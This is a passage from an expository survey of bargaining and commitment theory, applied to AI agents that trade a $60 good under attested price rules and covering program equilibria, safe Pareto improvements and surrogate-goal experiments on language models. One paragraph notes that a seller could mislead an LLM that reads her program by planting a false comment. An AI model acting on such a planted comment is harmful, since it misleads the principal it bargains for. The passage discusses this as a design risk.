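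In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), Ellingsen and Miettinen let each side choose its own threshold and charge it a small cost *c* for committing. They first assume that commitments never fail. They then remove every strategy that does worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does, and repeat this until no more can be removed, since each round can make further strategies inferior. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), Pei restates the argument in two steps, which are easy to follow with the $60 good if both sides care only about their average gains.

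The seller should never pay for a rule that demands $80 or less. If the buyer is flexible, she gets $80 without one. If he has committed to a price, she can accept it without a rule, and a rule could only lose her the sale. By the same reasoning, the buyer should never pay for a rule that lets him go as high as $80.

Each side now knows that any rule the other loads will clash with its own. Suppose the seller considers a $95 threshold, which gains her $35 − *c* if the buyer is flexible and costs her *c* if he is committed. She could instead demand $100 with probability 7/8 and otherwise stay flexible. Against a flexible buyer, this earns an average of 7/8 × $40 + 1/8 × $20 = $37.50, minus 7/8 of *c*. Against a committed buyer, she pays *c* only 7/8 of the time. The gamble is better in both cases, so she drops the $95 rule. A similar gamble beats every other threshold between $80 and $100,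 because a lower demand is just as likely to end in impasse and earns less when it succeeds.

Each side is left with two choices, to demand everything or to stay flexible. There are three equilibria, in which the seller gets the whole surplus, the buyer gets it, or both sides randomise. If both randomise and each commits with probability *x*, a side expects 40(1 − *x*) − *c* from committing and 20(1 − *x*) from staying flexible. These are equal when *x* = 1 − *c*/20. If a commitment costs $1, each side commits 95% of the time, about 90% of sales fail and each side expects a gain of $1. If it costs 10 cents, 99% of sales fail and each side expects 10 cents. In this equilibrium, lowering the cost of commitment therefore reduces what both sides expect to gain.

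*Disagreement and Authority*, an earlier working paper by Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), concluded that the only viable alternative to costly conflict is a very unequal relationship in which one side has authority over the other. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a model in which the two sides meet only once and any commitment costs something. If commitments were free, both sides could load rules at exactly $80 and neither would gain by changing. If a rule cost even one cent, the seller would rather go without one, since a buyer bound to $80 would pay her $80 anyway. But if the buyer expects her to have no rule, he will demand everything.

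Pei finds that this can change when the same two sides bargain repeatedly and each division becomes the default for next time. Giving way once then weakens a side's position in later rounds. If both sides are patient and the cost of committing is low, there are equilibria in which they commit to demanding half the surplus in almost every round. They must still occasionally demand everything or make no commitment, because a side that could count on the other to demand half would avoid the cost of committing itself. The model also has inefficient equilibria, so it shows only that fair demands are possible. Agents for two firms that trade every week might reach them, but the result doesn't extend to two strangers bargaining once over a used good, because they have no later rounds.

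### When nobody is sure who can back down

These results assume that a commitment always holds, but a principal may find a way around her agent. Suppose only the seller has committed, to $95, and the buyer thinks there is a probability *q* that she has no other way to sell. If she does have one, he expects her to come back and settle at $80. He gains $20(1 − *q*) on average by refusing and $5 by paying, so he pays only if *q* is at least 75%. More generally, he will meet any threshold up to $(80 + 20*q*), which is $90 when *q* is 50%.

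Vincent Crawford's 1982 model gives both sides this kind of uncertainty. Dutta (2011) describes and reworks the model in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*. The two sides announce their demands simultaneously, before either knows how hard it will be to back down. If the demands clash, each side learns privately whether backing down would cost it nothing or more than the whole surplus. The high cost has probability *q*, and a side that faces it always holds firm.

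Dutta's version has an equilibrium in which each side demands a share (1 + *q*)/2 of the surplus. If *q* is 0.5, the seller asks for $90 and the buyer offers $70. If both are free, they trade at $80. If only one is bound, that side gets its price. If both are bound, which happens with probability *q*², or 25%, there is no sale.

To see why rational people would take this risk, suppose that *q* is 20%, both sides are about to demand $80, and the seller considers asking for $99 instead. For simplicity, assume both sides find out who is bound before they respond. There is a 16% chance that she is bound and he is free, in which case she gains $19. There is a 4% chance that both are bound, in which case she loses the $20 she would have had. In every other case she can still accept his $80 at no cost. On average, asking for $99 earns her an extra $2.24, and the buyer has the same incentive. Crawford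 showed that when the high cost is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. Dutta finds that this is true whenever *q* is below one half.

Impasse can also occur when *q* is high, because each side then offers the other so little. If *q* is 90%, the seller asks for $98 and the buyer offers $62. The seller could avoid any risk by asking for $62, but she would gain only $2. If she asks for $98, the sale fails 81% of the time, but her expected gain is $3.80.

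### What more reliable commitments do to the surplus

Ellingsen and Miettinen also study commitments that can fail. Each side's attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability *q* below 1, independently of the other's. The process of elimination now leaves only one outcome, in which both sides try to commit to the whole surplus. They reach an impasse whenever both succeed, which happens with probability *q*².

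If only one attempt succeeds, that side takes the full $40. If both fail, the two sides fall back on a division that, as Tatur points out, the model simply takes as given. Suppose it is an even split. Before the cost of the attempts, the expected total gain is

40(1 − *q*²),

and this total would be the same for any other fallback division.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of impasse | Expected total gain | Each side expects |
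|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $40.00 | $20.00 |
| 10% | 1% | $39.60 | $19.80 |
| 50% | 25% | $30.00 | $15.00 |
| 90% | 81% | $7.60 | $3.80 |
| 99% | 98% | $0.80 | $0.40 |

Both sides try to commit even when it leaves them with so little. Suppose the buyer is trying. If the seller doesn't try, she gets $20 when his attempt fails and nothing when it succeeds, so she expects 20(1 − *q*). If she does try, she expects 20(1 − *q*²) − *c*. Trying is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than

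20*q*(1 − *q*),

which is $5 at a *q* of 50% and $1.80 at 90%. If the buyer is not trying, she gains even more by doing so. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which the best choice for each side, whatever the other does, leaves both worse off than if neither had made it.

Better attestation raises *q*, and each side has a reason to want it. Suppose both start with commitments that succeed half the time, and the seller alone improves hers to 90%. Her expected gain rises from $15 to $19, the buyer's falls from $15 to $3, and the total falls by $8. If the buyer then raises his to 90% too, each expects $3.80. Neither will go back to the less reliable commitment, because whoever did would expect $3.

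The incentives change when *q* is 1 or just below it. If the buyer's commitment can't fail, the seller gains nothing by trying to match it and loses *c*. A seller who expects him to commit will therefore stay flexible, and the two lopsided outcomes become possible again. The same happens at a *q* of 99.5%, where trying to match the buyer is worth about 10 cents, less than the 19 cents an hour that the guardrail researchers paid for their enclave.

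The two sides can still reach an impasse when commitments are perfectly reliable (*q* = 1). The equilibrium in which both sides randomise also exists in this case, and its rate of impasse is nearly the same as when *q* is just below 1. Perfect reliability helps only if the two sides can tell which of them should give way, for example because one side's proof arrives before the other has committed.

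The figures in the table depend on the two attempts failing independently, which may not be realistic for software. Suppose both agents run on the same make of chip, and only a flaw in that chip can release them. Then either both commitments hold or both fail. If the buyer is trying to commit, the seller gains nothing by trying too, because she would be bound only when he was. The game is then Chicken, as it is when commitments never fail.

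The model also assumes that a flexible buyer will accept a price of $100, even though he gains nothing at that price. But impasse would be just as likely if the demands were $95 and $65, because the two rules would still be incompatible.

### When a greedy demand stiffens the other side

Dutta objects that in this model, a side's chance of holding firm does not depend on what the other side demands. A buyer who would gain $15 by giving in should be more likely to give in than one who would gain $1.

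Dutta therefore studies disputes in which the penalty for backing down can be anything from zero to more than the whole surplus. Both sides learn the penalties, with a little noise, after making their demands. One of his examples is the anti-corruption campaign led by Anna Hazare in India. Nobody knew which way public opinion would go. The campaign won so much support that Hazare could not easily retreat, and the government, which had less to lose, backed down.

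In this version the risk of impasse often disappears. If both sides face the same cost, there is never an impasse as long as they don't randomise their demands. If their costs are independent, there is none as long as high costs are at least as likely as under a uniform distribution from zero to the whole surplus. A side that demands more is less likely to win, because the other side finds it harder to concede.

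A simpler model in Dutta (2012), *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, shows the mechanism more clearly. Both sides know from the start what backing down will cost, and the cost rises with the amount conceded. Suppose it is $1 for every dollar conceded. The seller demands $95 and the buyer offers $80. If the seller gives in, she gains $20 from the sale and pays $15 for backing down, so she keeps $5. If the buyer gives in, he gains $5 and pays $15, so he would rather have no deal. Her high demand has therefore committed him to his offer. She knows this and accepts $80, but she would have kept the whole $20 if she had asked for $80 in the first place.

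The two sides therefore avoid demands that clash. Write *k*ₛ and *k*ᵦ for what each dollar conceded costs the seller and the buyer. Dutta shows that, if neither randomises, the buyer's gain divided by the seller's must lie between

*k*ᵦ/(1 + *k*ₛ) and (1 + *k*ᵦ)/*k*ₛ.

With both costs at $1, the price can be anything from $73.33 to $86.67. At $9, the range is $78.95 to $81.05. As both costs grow without limit in a fixed ratio, the range shrinks to a single price that divides the surplus in that ratio. A seller whose cost is always three times the buyer's would end up with $30 of the $40 surplus, at a price of $90.

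Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, extends the model to many rounds. If neither side backs down, they make new demands in the next round, when the surplus is worth less to them. Dutta finds that they agree immediately if they always abandon plans that both would like to renegotiate, which he thinks reasonably describes bargainers who know each other well. Other equilibria have delays, and in some of these the two sides open with extreme demands and soften them over time. When the costs of backing down are very high, the division again depends on the ratio of the two sides' costs, and on how patient each side is.

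An attested acceptance rule fits these models poorly because it rules out $94.99 as firmly as $61. A bond fits better if the forfeit grows with the discount, for example if the seller loses $2 for every dollar below $95. The models suggest that two sides bound this way would make compatible demands, while two sides with rigid rules can easily deadlock.

### Commitments that wear out

A deadlock can end if the commitments behind it are temporary. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) model commitments that lapse at random, after which the negotiator is free to make a new one. Both sides start with incompatible demands and wait until one side's commitment lapses. They then reach a deal, so the conflict delays the sale instead of preventing it.

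The delay can still be expensive. If each rule has a 10% chance of lapsing on any day, the chance that at least one lapses that day is 19%. If each day of waiting reduces the gain by 1%, the two sides lose about $2 of their $40 on average. If each rule's daily chance of lapsing is only 1%, they lose about $13.

Ellingsen and Miettinen find that when commitments lapse sooner, the terms of the deal are more equal. This is probably because a buyer whose rule has just lapsed could load a new one and wait for the seller's to lapse in turn. The shorter that wait, the more the seller has to offer him to settle now. On average, a side gets more of the surplus if it is more patient, more strongly committed or less averse to risk. So each side would like its commitment to last longer than the other's, although both lose when commitments last a long time.

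The model fits enclaves that crash, or security updates that force an owner to retire old code, better than it fits a rule with a known expiry date.

### More than two parties

Deals that need many parties' agreement are even more vulnerable. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) studies three or more parties who divide a surplus over repeated rounds. At the start of each round, every party can declare the minimum share it will accept. Each declaration binds for that round with probability ρ. A randomly chosen party then proposes a division, and the others vote.

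If the vote must be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone makes the most aggressive demand possible, hoping that everyone else's commitment will fail. They then reach a deal only if at most one commitment holds. If each commitment holds with probability ρ = 1/2, three parties reach a deal in half of all rounds, and ten parties in about 1%. No party gains by softening its demand alone, because it would get only what it could expect from waiting for another round.

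Moderate demands can also form an equilibrium under unanimity, but only if ρ is high enough, and the required ρ rises with the number of parties. An aggressive demand benefits the party making it only when someone else's commitment fails, so it offers little gain if commitments nearly always hold. Commitments are free in this model, whereas in the two-party model from 2008 the cost of committing rules out moderate commitments. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that unanimity does most harm when there are many parties and long gaps between sessions.

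Bargaining in international organisations gives some reason to take the model seriously. NATO admits new members only by unanimous consent, and expert observers saw the Turkish president's public stand over the Finnish and Swedish applications as an attempt to win concessions from the other members.

Under majority rule, the delays disappear. If two votes out of three are enough, the proposer needs only one other vote and will seek it from the party with the lower minimum, leaving the other party out. Each party therefore has a reason to set its minimum slightly below its rival's, and this competition continues until the minimums no longer delay agreement. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that every rule short of unanimity has this effect, even one that requires the consent of all parties but one.

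A sale between one seller and one buyer needs the consent of both, so it has the weakness of unanimity. A second buyer would change this, because the seller needs only one of them. If one buyer's agent won't go above $65 and another's won't go above $70, the seller can sell to the second, and the first buyer's commitment has only priced him out.

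## Conditional commitments and other ways to avoid impasse

A seller whose fixed rule refuses $94 from every buyer cannot reach a deal with one whose agent cannot go above $65. But if the two enclaves exchange attestations, her program can read the buyer's code before it settles on a price. She can then make a conditional commitment, which depends on what the buyer has committed to. Ideally, her program would hold firm against a greedy buyer and still close a deal with a reasonable one.

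### A program that recognises its own copy

A computer can both run a program and read it as a file. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses this fact to study players who submit programs instead of choosing moves. The idea goes back to a 1988 paper by Howard, according to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013). In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers decide whether to share their disk space. Both gain if both share, but each gains more by using the other's space and sharing nothing. Suppose each submits the same program, which shares if the other program is identical to it and otherwise refuses. The texts match, so both share. A programmer who submits anything else is refused and ends up worse off.

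Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only his own. For the $60 good, both sides could load this one:

```
if the other program is identical to this one:
    trade at $80
otherwise, if this side is selling:
    refuse anything under $80
otherwise:
    refuse anything over $80
```

If the seller replaces her copy with a program that demands $95, the texts no longer match. The buyer's copy then rejects any price above $80, and she sells nothing. The buyer has no reason to change his copy either.

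So far the program does little more than two fixed thresholds of $80 would, and as with the thresholds, a side that has to pay for its copy would rather go without. Tennenholtz's general construction ends more harshly, by holding a player with any other program to the worst result it can impose. Here that means refusing every offer. The seller then has to load the program to make a sale, but she would also lose the sale if her copy had a stray space in it.

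### Why almost any price can be an equilibrium

The argument also works for $64 or $97. If both sides load a version with the same price and the harsher ending, neither gains by changing it alone. Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any outcome the players could reach by acting independently, as long as each gets at least what it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff. Either side can refuse to trade, so for the $60 good this minimum is zero. Every price from $60 to $100 qualifies, as does no sale.

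*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends the result to outcomes that need a shared lottery. (Game theorists use "folk theorem" for results showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria, usually because players meet repeatedly and can punish each other later.) In one of the paper's games, Tennenholtz's programs can give the two players at most 3⅛ each if they are treated equally, while a lottery gives them 5 each. The players don't have to trust each other to run the lottery fairly. Each submits a secret number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part and use the remainder to pick the outcome. If one player chooses a number at random, the other cannot influence the result. Players can also decline to commit and play the game as it stands.

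A conditional commitment has to refer to the other side's program, not to the price that program produces. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by requiring each commitment device to have a definite response to every device it might meet.

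The two sides must still choose among the equilibria. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale takes effect only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the buyer and seller will probably do so if they can talk first. But if the seller prefers the $95 contract and the buyer the $65 one, talking will mean doing the haggling they sent agents to do.

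DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how players can choose programs that fail to reach a deal even when the programs read each other perfectly. To adapt their example, suppose the seller thinks most buyers use a program that pays $95 to a seller who is rigidly bound to $95, and offers everyone else $65. A buyer might choose this program because it exploits flexible sellers and avoids deadlock with rigid ones. The seller's best reply is to bind herself rigidly to $95. If the buyer has the corresponding belief about sellers, he binds himself rigidly to $65, and they don't trade because each expected the other to adapt. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* likewise warns that letting players inspect each other's code may make aggressive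 commitments more attractive by making them more credible.

The $80 program gives the seller no such encouragement, since a $95 rule earns her nothing against it. But if she has already irrevocably loaded that rule, the program does not help, and both sides lose the sale.

### Reading code that is not an exact copy

Two firms are unlikely to write identical programs by chance, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". A program can instead respond to what the other program does. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program for the disk-sharing problem that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise copies what the other program does against it. It runs the other program to find this out. The other program may run it in turn, but the small chance of cooperating outright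 eventually ends the loop. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do, so they use language models to read code approximately, as *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had done shortly before. This tolerates small differences in wording, but a seller might be able to mislead the model with a false comment in her code. For a single price, it would be simpler for both sides to fill in only the numbers in a published template.

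A program that can read the other side's code can still be unfair. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* gives the example of an agent that demands everything if it can prove that the other program will eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Two such programs could settle at $80, but a flexible buyer would pay such a seller $100.

Some designs do not require agents to read each other's code. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each agent announces what it plans to do, sees the other plans and decides whether to commit. The plans bind only if everyone commits, so a seller is never bound while the buyer is free. A seller who wants to bind only herself can decline and use her own enclave. *Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras) gives a machine-checked proof for a wrapper that lets agents commit to cooperating without revealing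 their code. It covers games in which mutual cooperation is the best outcome for everyone, so it does not settle how to divide $40.

### Accepting a greedy demand some of the time

A buyer facing a demand for $95 can also use the policy described under early commitment, accepting with a probability just under 20/35, or 57%, so that the seller does not gain by demanding that much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, proposed this kind of graded refusal in a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. An attested program could carry out the policy, using the two-number lottery to decide each case.

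Against a seller already bound to $95, graded refusal does better than the $80 program. The sale goes through more than half the time, and the buyer's expected gain is about $2.86 instead of nothing.

Now suppose the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. If the seller asks for the price she thinks fair, the buyer accepts with a probability just below

(gain he thinks fair for her) / (gain she asks for).

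The policy works well for small disagreements but poorly for large ones. If she thinks $82 is fair and he thinks $78 is, the chance of a trade is 18/22, or about 82%. It falls to a third with $90 and $70, and to 14% with $95 and $65. If both followed rigid rules, they would never trade in any of these cases.

It also lets each side choose a standard of fairness that favors it. A buyer who declares that $65 is fair will accept $80 only a quarter of the time, and the seller can expect to gain no more than $5 from him, whatever price she asks. She can defend herself by applying her own graded refusal to his offers, but then each side is punishing the other for a standard that may be sincere.

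The buyer must also know the seller's reservation price. If the good is really worth $70 to the seller, she gains $25 from a sale at $95. She then expects to gain about $14.30 from demanding $95, compared with $10 from asking for $80, so the 57% rule no longer deters her.

### A clause that runs only when thresholds clash

The remedies so far ask each side to give up an aggressive threshold. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) consider what principals can do without deciding how their agents ought to bargain. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, however the agents would have played. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties about to fight over a territory. They could avoid the war by telling their delegates to accept a lottery in which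 each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements from programs that can renegotiate. The seller keeps her $95 rule as a default and adds a clause, which works as follows:

1. Check whether the buyer's program has a clause of the same kind.
2. Work out what the two default rules would do against each other.
3. If they would produce a sale, leave it alone.
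4. If they would deadlock and both clauses name the same replacement, such as a sale at $80, carry it out. Otherwise, follow the defaults.

A seller bound to $95 and a buyer bound to $65 would then trade at $80. A flexible buyer would still pay $95, because without a deadlock the clause would not apply. If both sides always had this clause, committing overnight would no longer risk deadlock. Each would commit, since this would now be better whatever the other did, and they would trade at $80.

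DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, by its own estimate, each side does at least as well with some renegotiation clause as without one. They assume that the other side will not treat a program more harshly for having a clause. They find this plausible because a program that does not end up renegotiating behaves just as its default would.

In their model, however, both sides submit their programs at the same time. Suppose the seller shows her program to a buyer who has not committed. If it lacks the clause, he pays $95. If it includes the clause, he can load a $65 limit and a matching clause and pay $80, which costs her $15. A seller who expects to commit first should therefore leave the clause out, while one who fears that both sides will commit at once should include it. The buyer's own clause does nothing if the seller has left hers out, so the deadlock remains if he has bound himself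 to $65.

The two sides also have to agree on the replacement price, which reopens part of the original dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. To reduce the risk of a mismatch, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of acceptable replacements. If the seller's clause allows $75 or more and the buyer's allows $85 or less, a fixed rule sets a price in the overlap. If she insists on $90 or more and he on $70 or less, there is no overlap and they are deadlocked again.

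Under somewhat stronger assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each side will be willing to renegotiate at least far enough to guarantee both a minimum. Each side's minimum is the least it could get in any outcome that wastes nothing. In their example, two AI assistants choose a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and a third is worth 1 to each. Missing the meeting is worth nothing, so a guarantee of 1 each is valuable. For the $60 good, however, the guaranteed minimum is $0 each, no better than an impasse, because a sale at $60 wastes nothing but leaves the seller with no gain, and a sale at $100 does the same to the buyer. If a marketplace allowed only prices from $70 to $90, the minimum would be $10 each.

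### Surrogate goals

A failed negotiation can harm the seller beyond the loss of the sale. Suppose the buyer threatens to spend $10 spreading rumours about her unless she accepts $65. If her agent refuses and the buyer carries out the threat, he loses $10 and she loses some of her reputation. To prevent this, she can give her agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from anything she cares about. For example, the agent could care as much about stopping the buyer from burning $10 as about stopping the rumours. The buyer can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting his price. If the agent refuses and the buyer burns the money, the seller's reputation is unharmed.

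Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried four ways of giving such a goal to a language model:

- They explained the goal in a single prompt.
- They fine-tuned a model (trained it further on examples) to respond to threats of burning money as it would to ordinary threats.
- They wrote a program that called the model three times in separate contexts. The model first decided whether the text contained a threat to burn money, then translated any such threat into the ordinary one, and finally responded to the translation.
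- They used the same three steps with a model fine-tuned for the translation.

The researchers tested these methods in 101 scenarios that GPT-4 drafted and they corrected. Each scenario came with a harmful threat, a threat to burn money and a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas. They sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often the model gave in. They first had to adjust the basic prompt, because some models never gave in to any threat, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones.

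Fine-tuning best matched the responses to the two serious threats, the three-step method was a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1% to 5%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%, and the single prompt changed them by a little over 5% when the model could reason before answering and more than 10% when it could not.

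The experiments used old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that the three-step method gave results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models could also choose only between giving in and refusing. When an agent can haggle by making counteroffers, it is less clear what the matching response to a surrogate threat would be.

The buyer has to believe that the agent takes the surrogate threat seriously. The three-step method may be the easiest to prove, because an attestation can show that the final response comes from a step that receives only the translated threat, though not that the model translates correctly.

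Surrogate goals are unusual in that they do not depend on an aggressive counterpart becoming less aggressive. A buyer who wants to commit to a threat can commit to burning money instead and lose nothing. He also gains nothing by switching, so Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the threatened agent could be slightly less willing to give in to harmful threats. But surrogate goals do not help against a plain refusal to pay more than $65, where the only harm is the lost sale.

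With some promises, the other side can detect a violation by watching what happens, without inspecting code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on such promises. One type is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. For instance, the buyer might promise not to spread rumours, though the seller would need some way to trace any rumours to him.

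### Expiry dates

A simpler way to limit the damage is to have each rule expire on a fixed date. Suppose two incompatible rules both expire after *n* days, the two sides then settle at $80, and a gain keeps a fraction δ of its value each day. The deadlock costs them 40(1 − δⁿ) in total. With five days and a loss of 1% a day, that is about $2, instead of the $40 they would lose if the rules never expired.

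The expiry date also weakens the commitment, as a time lock does. If only the seller has a rule, the highest threshold the buyer will meet now is

80 + 20(1 − δⁿ).

In this example she can get about $81. At a loss of 10% a day she could get about $88, but a deadlock would cost the two sides about $16. The extra amount she can win is always half of their combined loss in a deadlock, so a shorter term reduces both in proportion.

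An expiry date on the seller's rule helps her little if the buyer's rule is permanent. When her rule lapses, he is still bound, so she sells at $65. She can avoid this by making the expiry conditional, so that her rule lapses on Friday only if the buyer's attested code shows that his will too. If his won't, they are deadlocked again.

### Sealed thresholds and a shared enclave

Simultaneous sealed thresholds can remove the reward for speed, but they may still be incompatible. A platform could make moderate figures more attractive by setting the price halfway between the two thresholds whenever they overlap. But if each side knows the other's reservation price, any price from $60 to $100 is still an equilibrium, because each side does best to submit whatever figure it expects from the other.

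If a buyer and seller don't know each other's reservation prices, each has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose both reservation prices are equally likely to be anything from $60 to $140. In the simplest equilibrium, the two sides trade only if the good is worth at least $20 more to the buyer than to the seller, and they lose about 16% of the possible gains from trade. A better trading procedure would not remove the problem entirely. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which describes settings where no procedure can both give people a reason to be honest and complete every worthwhile sale.

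The two sides could instead enter their limits in a shared enclave that reports only whether they overlap and then deletes them, much as the *NDAI* enclave deletes a failed session. Suppose the seller will accept no less than $60. If the buyer will pay at most $50, both learn that they should stop negotiating, and neither has revealed a limit to the other. If the buyer will pay up to $100, they learn that a deal is possible, but they still have to agree on a price.

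The seller may prefer to enter $95. She would learn from a "yes" that the buyer can pay at least that much, and after a "no" she would want to try a lower figure. If she knows that his limit is a whole number of dollars between $60 and $100, she can find it in at most six tries. The enclave should therefore answer only once, but then after a "no" the two may miss a deal that both would have wanted. If she is irrevocably bound to $95, the enclave cannot change that. The buyer learns whether he can have the good at her price, which he can if his limit is $100 but not if he is bound to $65.

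*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds the option of revealing private information only if the other side has made a suitable commitment. In some of its examples, this option makes a fully efficient outcome possible when the ability to reveal information unconditionally would not. The seller's program could disclose her $60 reservation price only to a buyer's program that is bound to split the surplus evenly. She could support the figure with the dealer's written offer, but the buyer may have no comparable proof that the good is worth $100 to him.

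## Experiments with people and with AI negotiators

In theory, a self-interested buyer pays $95 for a good worth $100 to him, but real people often refuse such terms. Economists usually study this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to divide a sum of money and a responder can only accept or refuse. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, note that proposers typically offer 40% to 50% of the money and that responders are very likely to refuse 20% or less. At $95, the buyer would get 12.5% of the $40 surplus.

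### Showing the proposer what the responder will refuse

Chlaß and Miettinen tested what changes when one side can bind itself first. They recruited 288 students in Jena, Germany, and paired proposers with responders to divide €12 in whole euros. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing, so a deal created €10 of gain. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new partner every time. There were three versions of the game:

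- In the plain ultimatum game, the responder set the lowest amount she would accept, and the proposer made an offer without seeing it.
- In the second version, the proposer saw the responder's figure before making an offer. The responder could raise the figure afterwards but not lower it.
- In the third, both sides set minimums at the same time, and both saw the two figures before the proposer made an offer.

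The second version comes close to an attested threshold, because the software enforced the figure and the proposer knew it. Self-interested responders should have demanded €10, leaving the proposer with the €2 she would get anyway, but none of them did. Across the two versions with commitment, responders demanded €6.45 on average, according to a regression that treats a demand of €6 as lying anywhere from €6 to €6.99. The plain average is probably nearer €6, an even split of the €12.

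Even these modest commitments raised responders' earnings. By the last rounds, responders earned €2.31 more per round than in the plain game if only they could commit, and €2.42 more if both sides could. Proposers' earnings did not differ significantly from those in the plain game. The extra money came mostly from deals that would otherwise have failed. Agreement was 21 percentage points more likely when only the responder could commit, and 26 points more likely when both could. Since an impasse wastes €10, those 21 points are worth about €2.10 per pair, compared with the responders' gain of €2.31.

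Chlaß and Miettinen call the difference in agreement surprising, because self-interested players would reach a deal in every version. Part of the explanation may be that a proposer who offers €4 in the plain game does not know that the responder is holding out for €5. If she can see that figure, she can raise her offer to match.

The responders did not end up ahead of the proposers. When only responders could commit, the two sides earned about the same, and when both could, proposers earned 35 cents more on average. (The paper's conclusion gives the responder the higher payoff when only she can commit, but its results show no significant difference.)

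In the third version, the proposer had no reason to set a minimum, since she would see the responder's figure and could offer exactly that. Proposers set minimums anyway, mostly at half. By the last rounds, nearly all the figures on both sides were €5 or €6, and they almost never clashed. Conflict was much rarer than in the models where both sides demand everything, but those models assume that commitments cost something or sometimes fail, and here they were free and certain. The students also improved with practice, which two strangers bargaining once over a used good would not have. The agreement rate rose by about 1.3 percentage points per round when only the responder could commit and 2.1 points when both could.

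### Why the responders asked for so little

Chlaß and Miettinen consider four explanations. They think a dislike of unequal outcomes can explain why people reject small offers, but not why responders' commitments were closer to an even split than proposers' offers were in the plain game. A model in which people make random mistakes, but make expensive ones less often, fits the second version of the game but does not explain why proposers in the third version committed to half. They favour the other two explanations, reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity.

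In their reciprocity model, a player gives some weight θ to the other's payoff. The weight is positive if the other's earlier move still allows her more than half of the money, and negative if it rules out even half. A responder who demands *c* euros, with *c* above 6, makes the proposer spiteful. The proposer then values a deal at (12 − *c*) − θ*c* and an impasse at 2, so she lets the deal fail if

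*c* > 10/(1 + θ).

If θ is two thirds, the limit is €6, which is half the total, and any demand above it fails. In the plain game, a responder with the same θ accepts €4 but no less, so the proposer offers €4 and keeps €8.

The proposer seems to do better by moving first than the responder does, but she would get €2 of her €8 even without a deal. In the model, the first mover gets €6 of the €10 gain in both games. In the data, proposers in the plain game offered 40% on average, or €4.80, and kept €7.20, €5.20 more than they would get without a deal. By this measure, responders who demanded about €6 were at least as greedy as the proposers. Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that the responders were less aggressive, but they compare shares of the whole €12. For the $60 good, six tenths of the gain would put the seller's threshold at $84, well below $95.

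The second explanation is that people care how many real choices each side has. In the plain game, the proposer can pick from many divisions, while the responder can only say yes or no. A moderate commitment by the responder reduces this inequality but still leaves the proposer some choice. Chlaß and Miettinen gave the students a test of moral reasoning. Responders whose reasoning relied more on equal rights set higher minimums in the plain game, although the effect weakened with experience. This is only modest support for the explanation because it is a correlation.

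Both explanations rest on resentment or a sense of fairness, and a purchasing program that compares $95 with $100 has neither. Language models are harder to predict. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) cites several studies in which models rejected low offers in the ultimatum game, as people do, unless instructed to be purely rational. The buyer may also be monitoring his agent. If it reports a fixed demand for $95, he can get irritated and tell it to refuse, even if the software would have paid.

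### People often leave themselves a way out

In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (2023), Chen, Wang and Zong let responders choose how firmly to bind themselves, whereas the students in Jena could not choose a weaker commitment. Each responder announced a minimum and chose the penalty she would pay if she accepted less.

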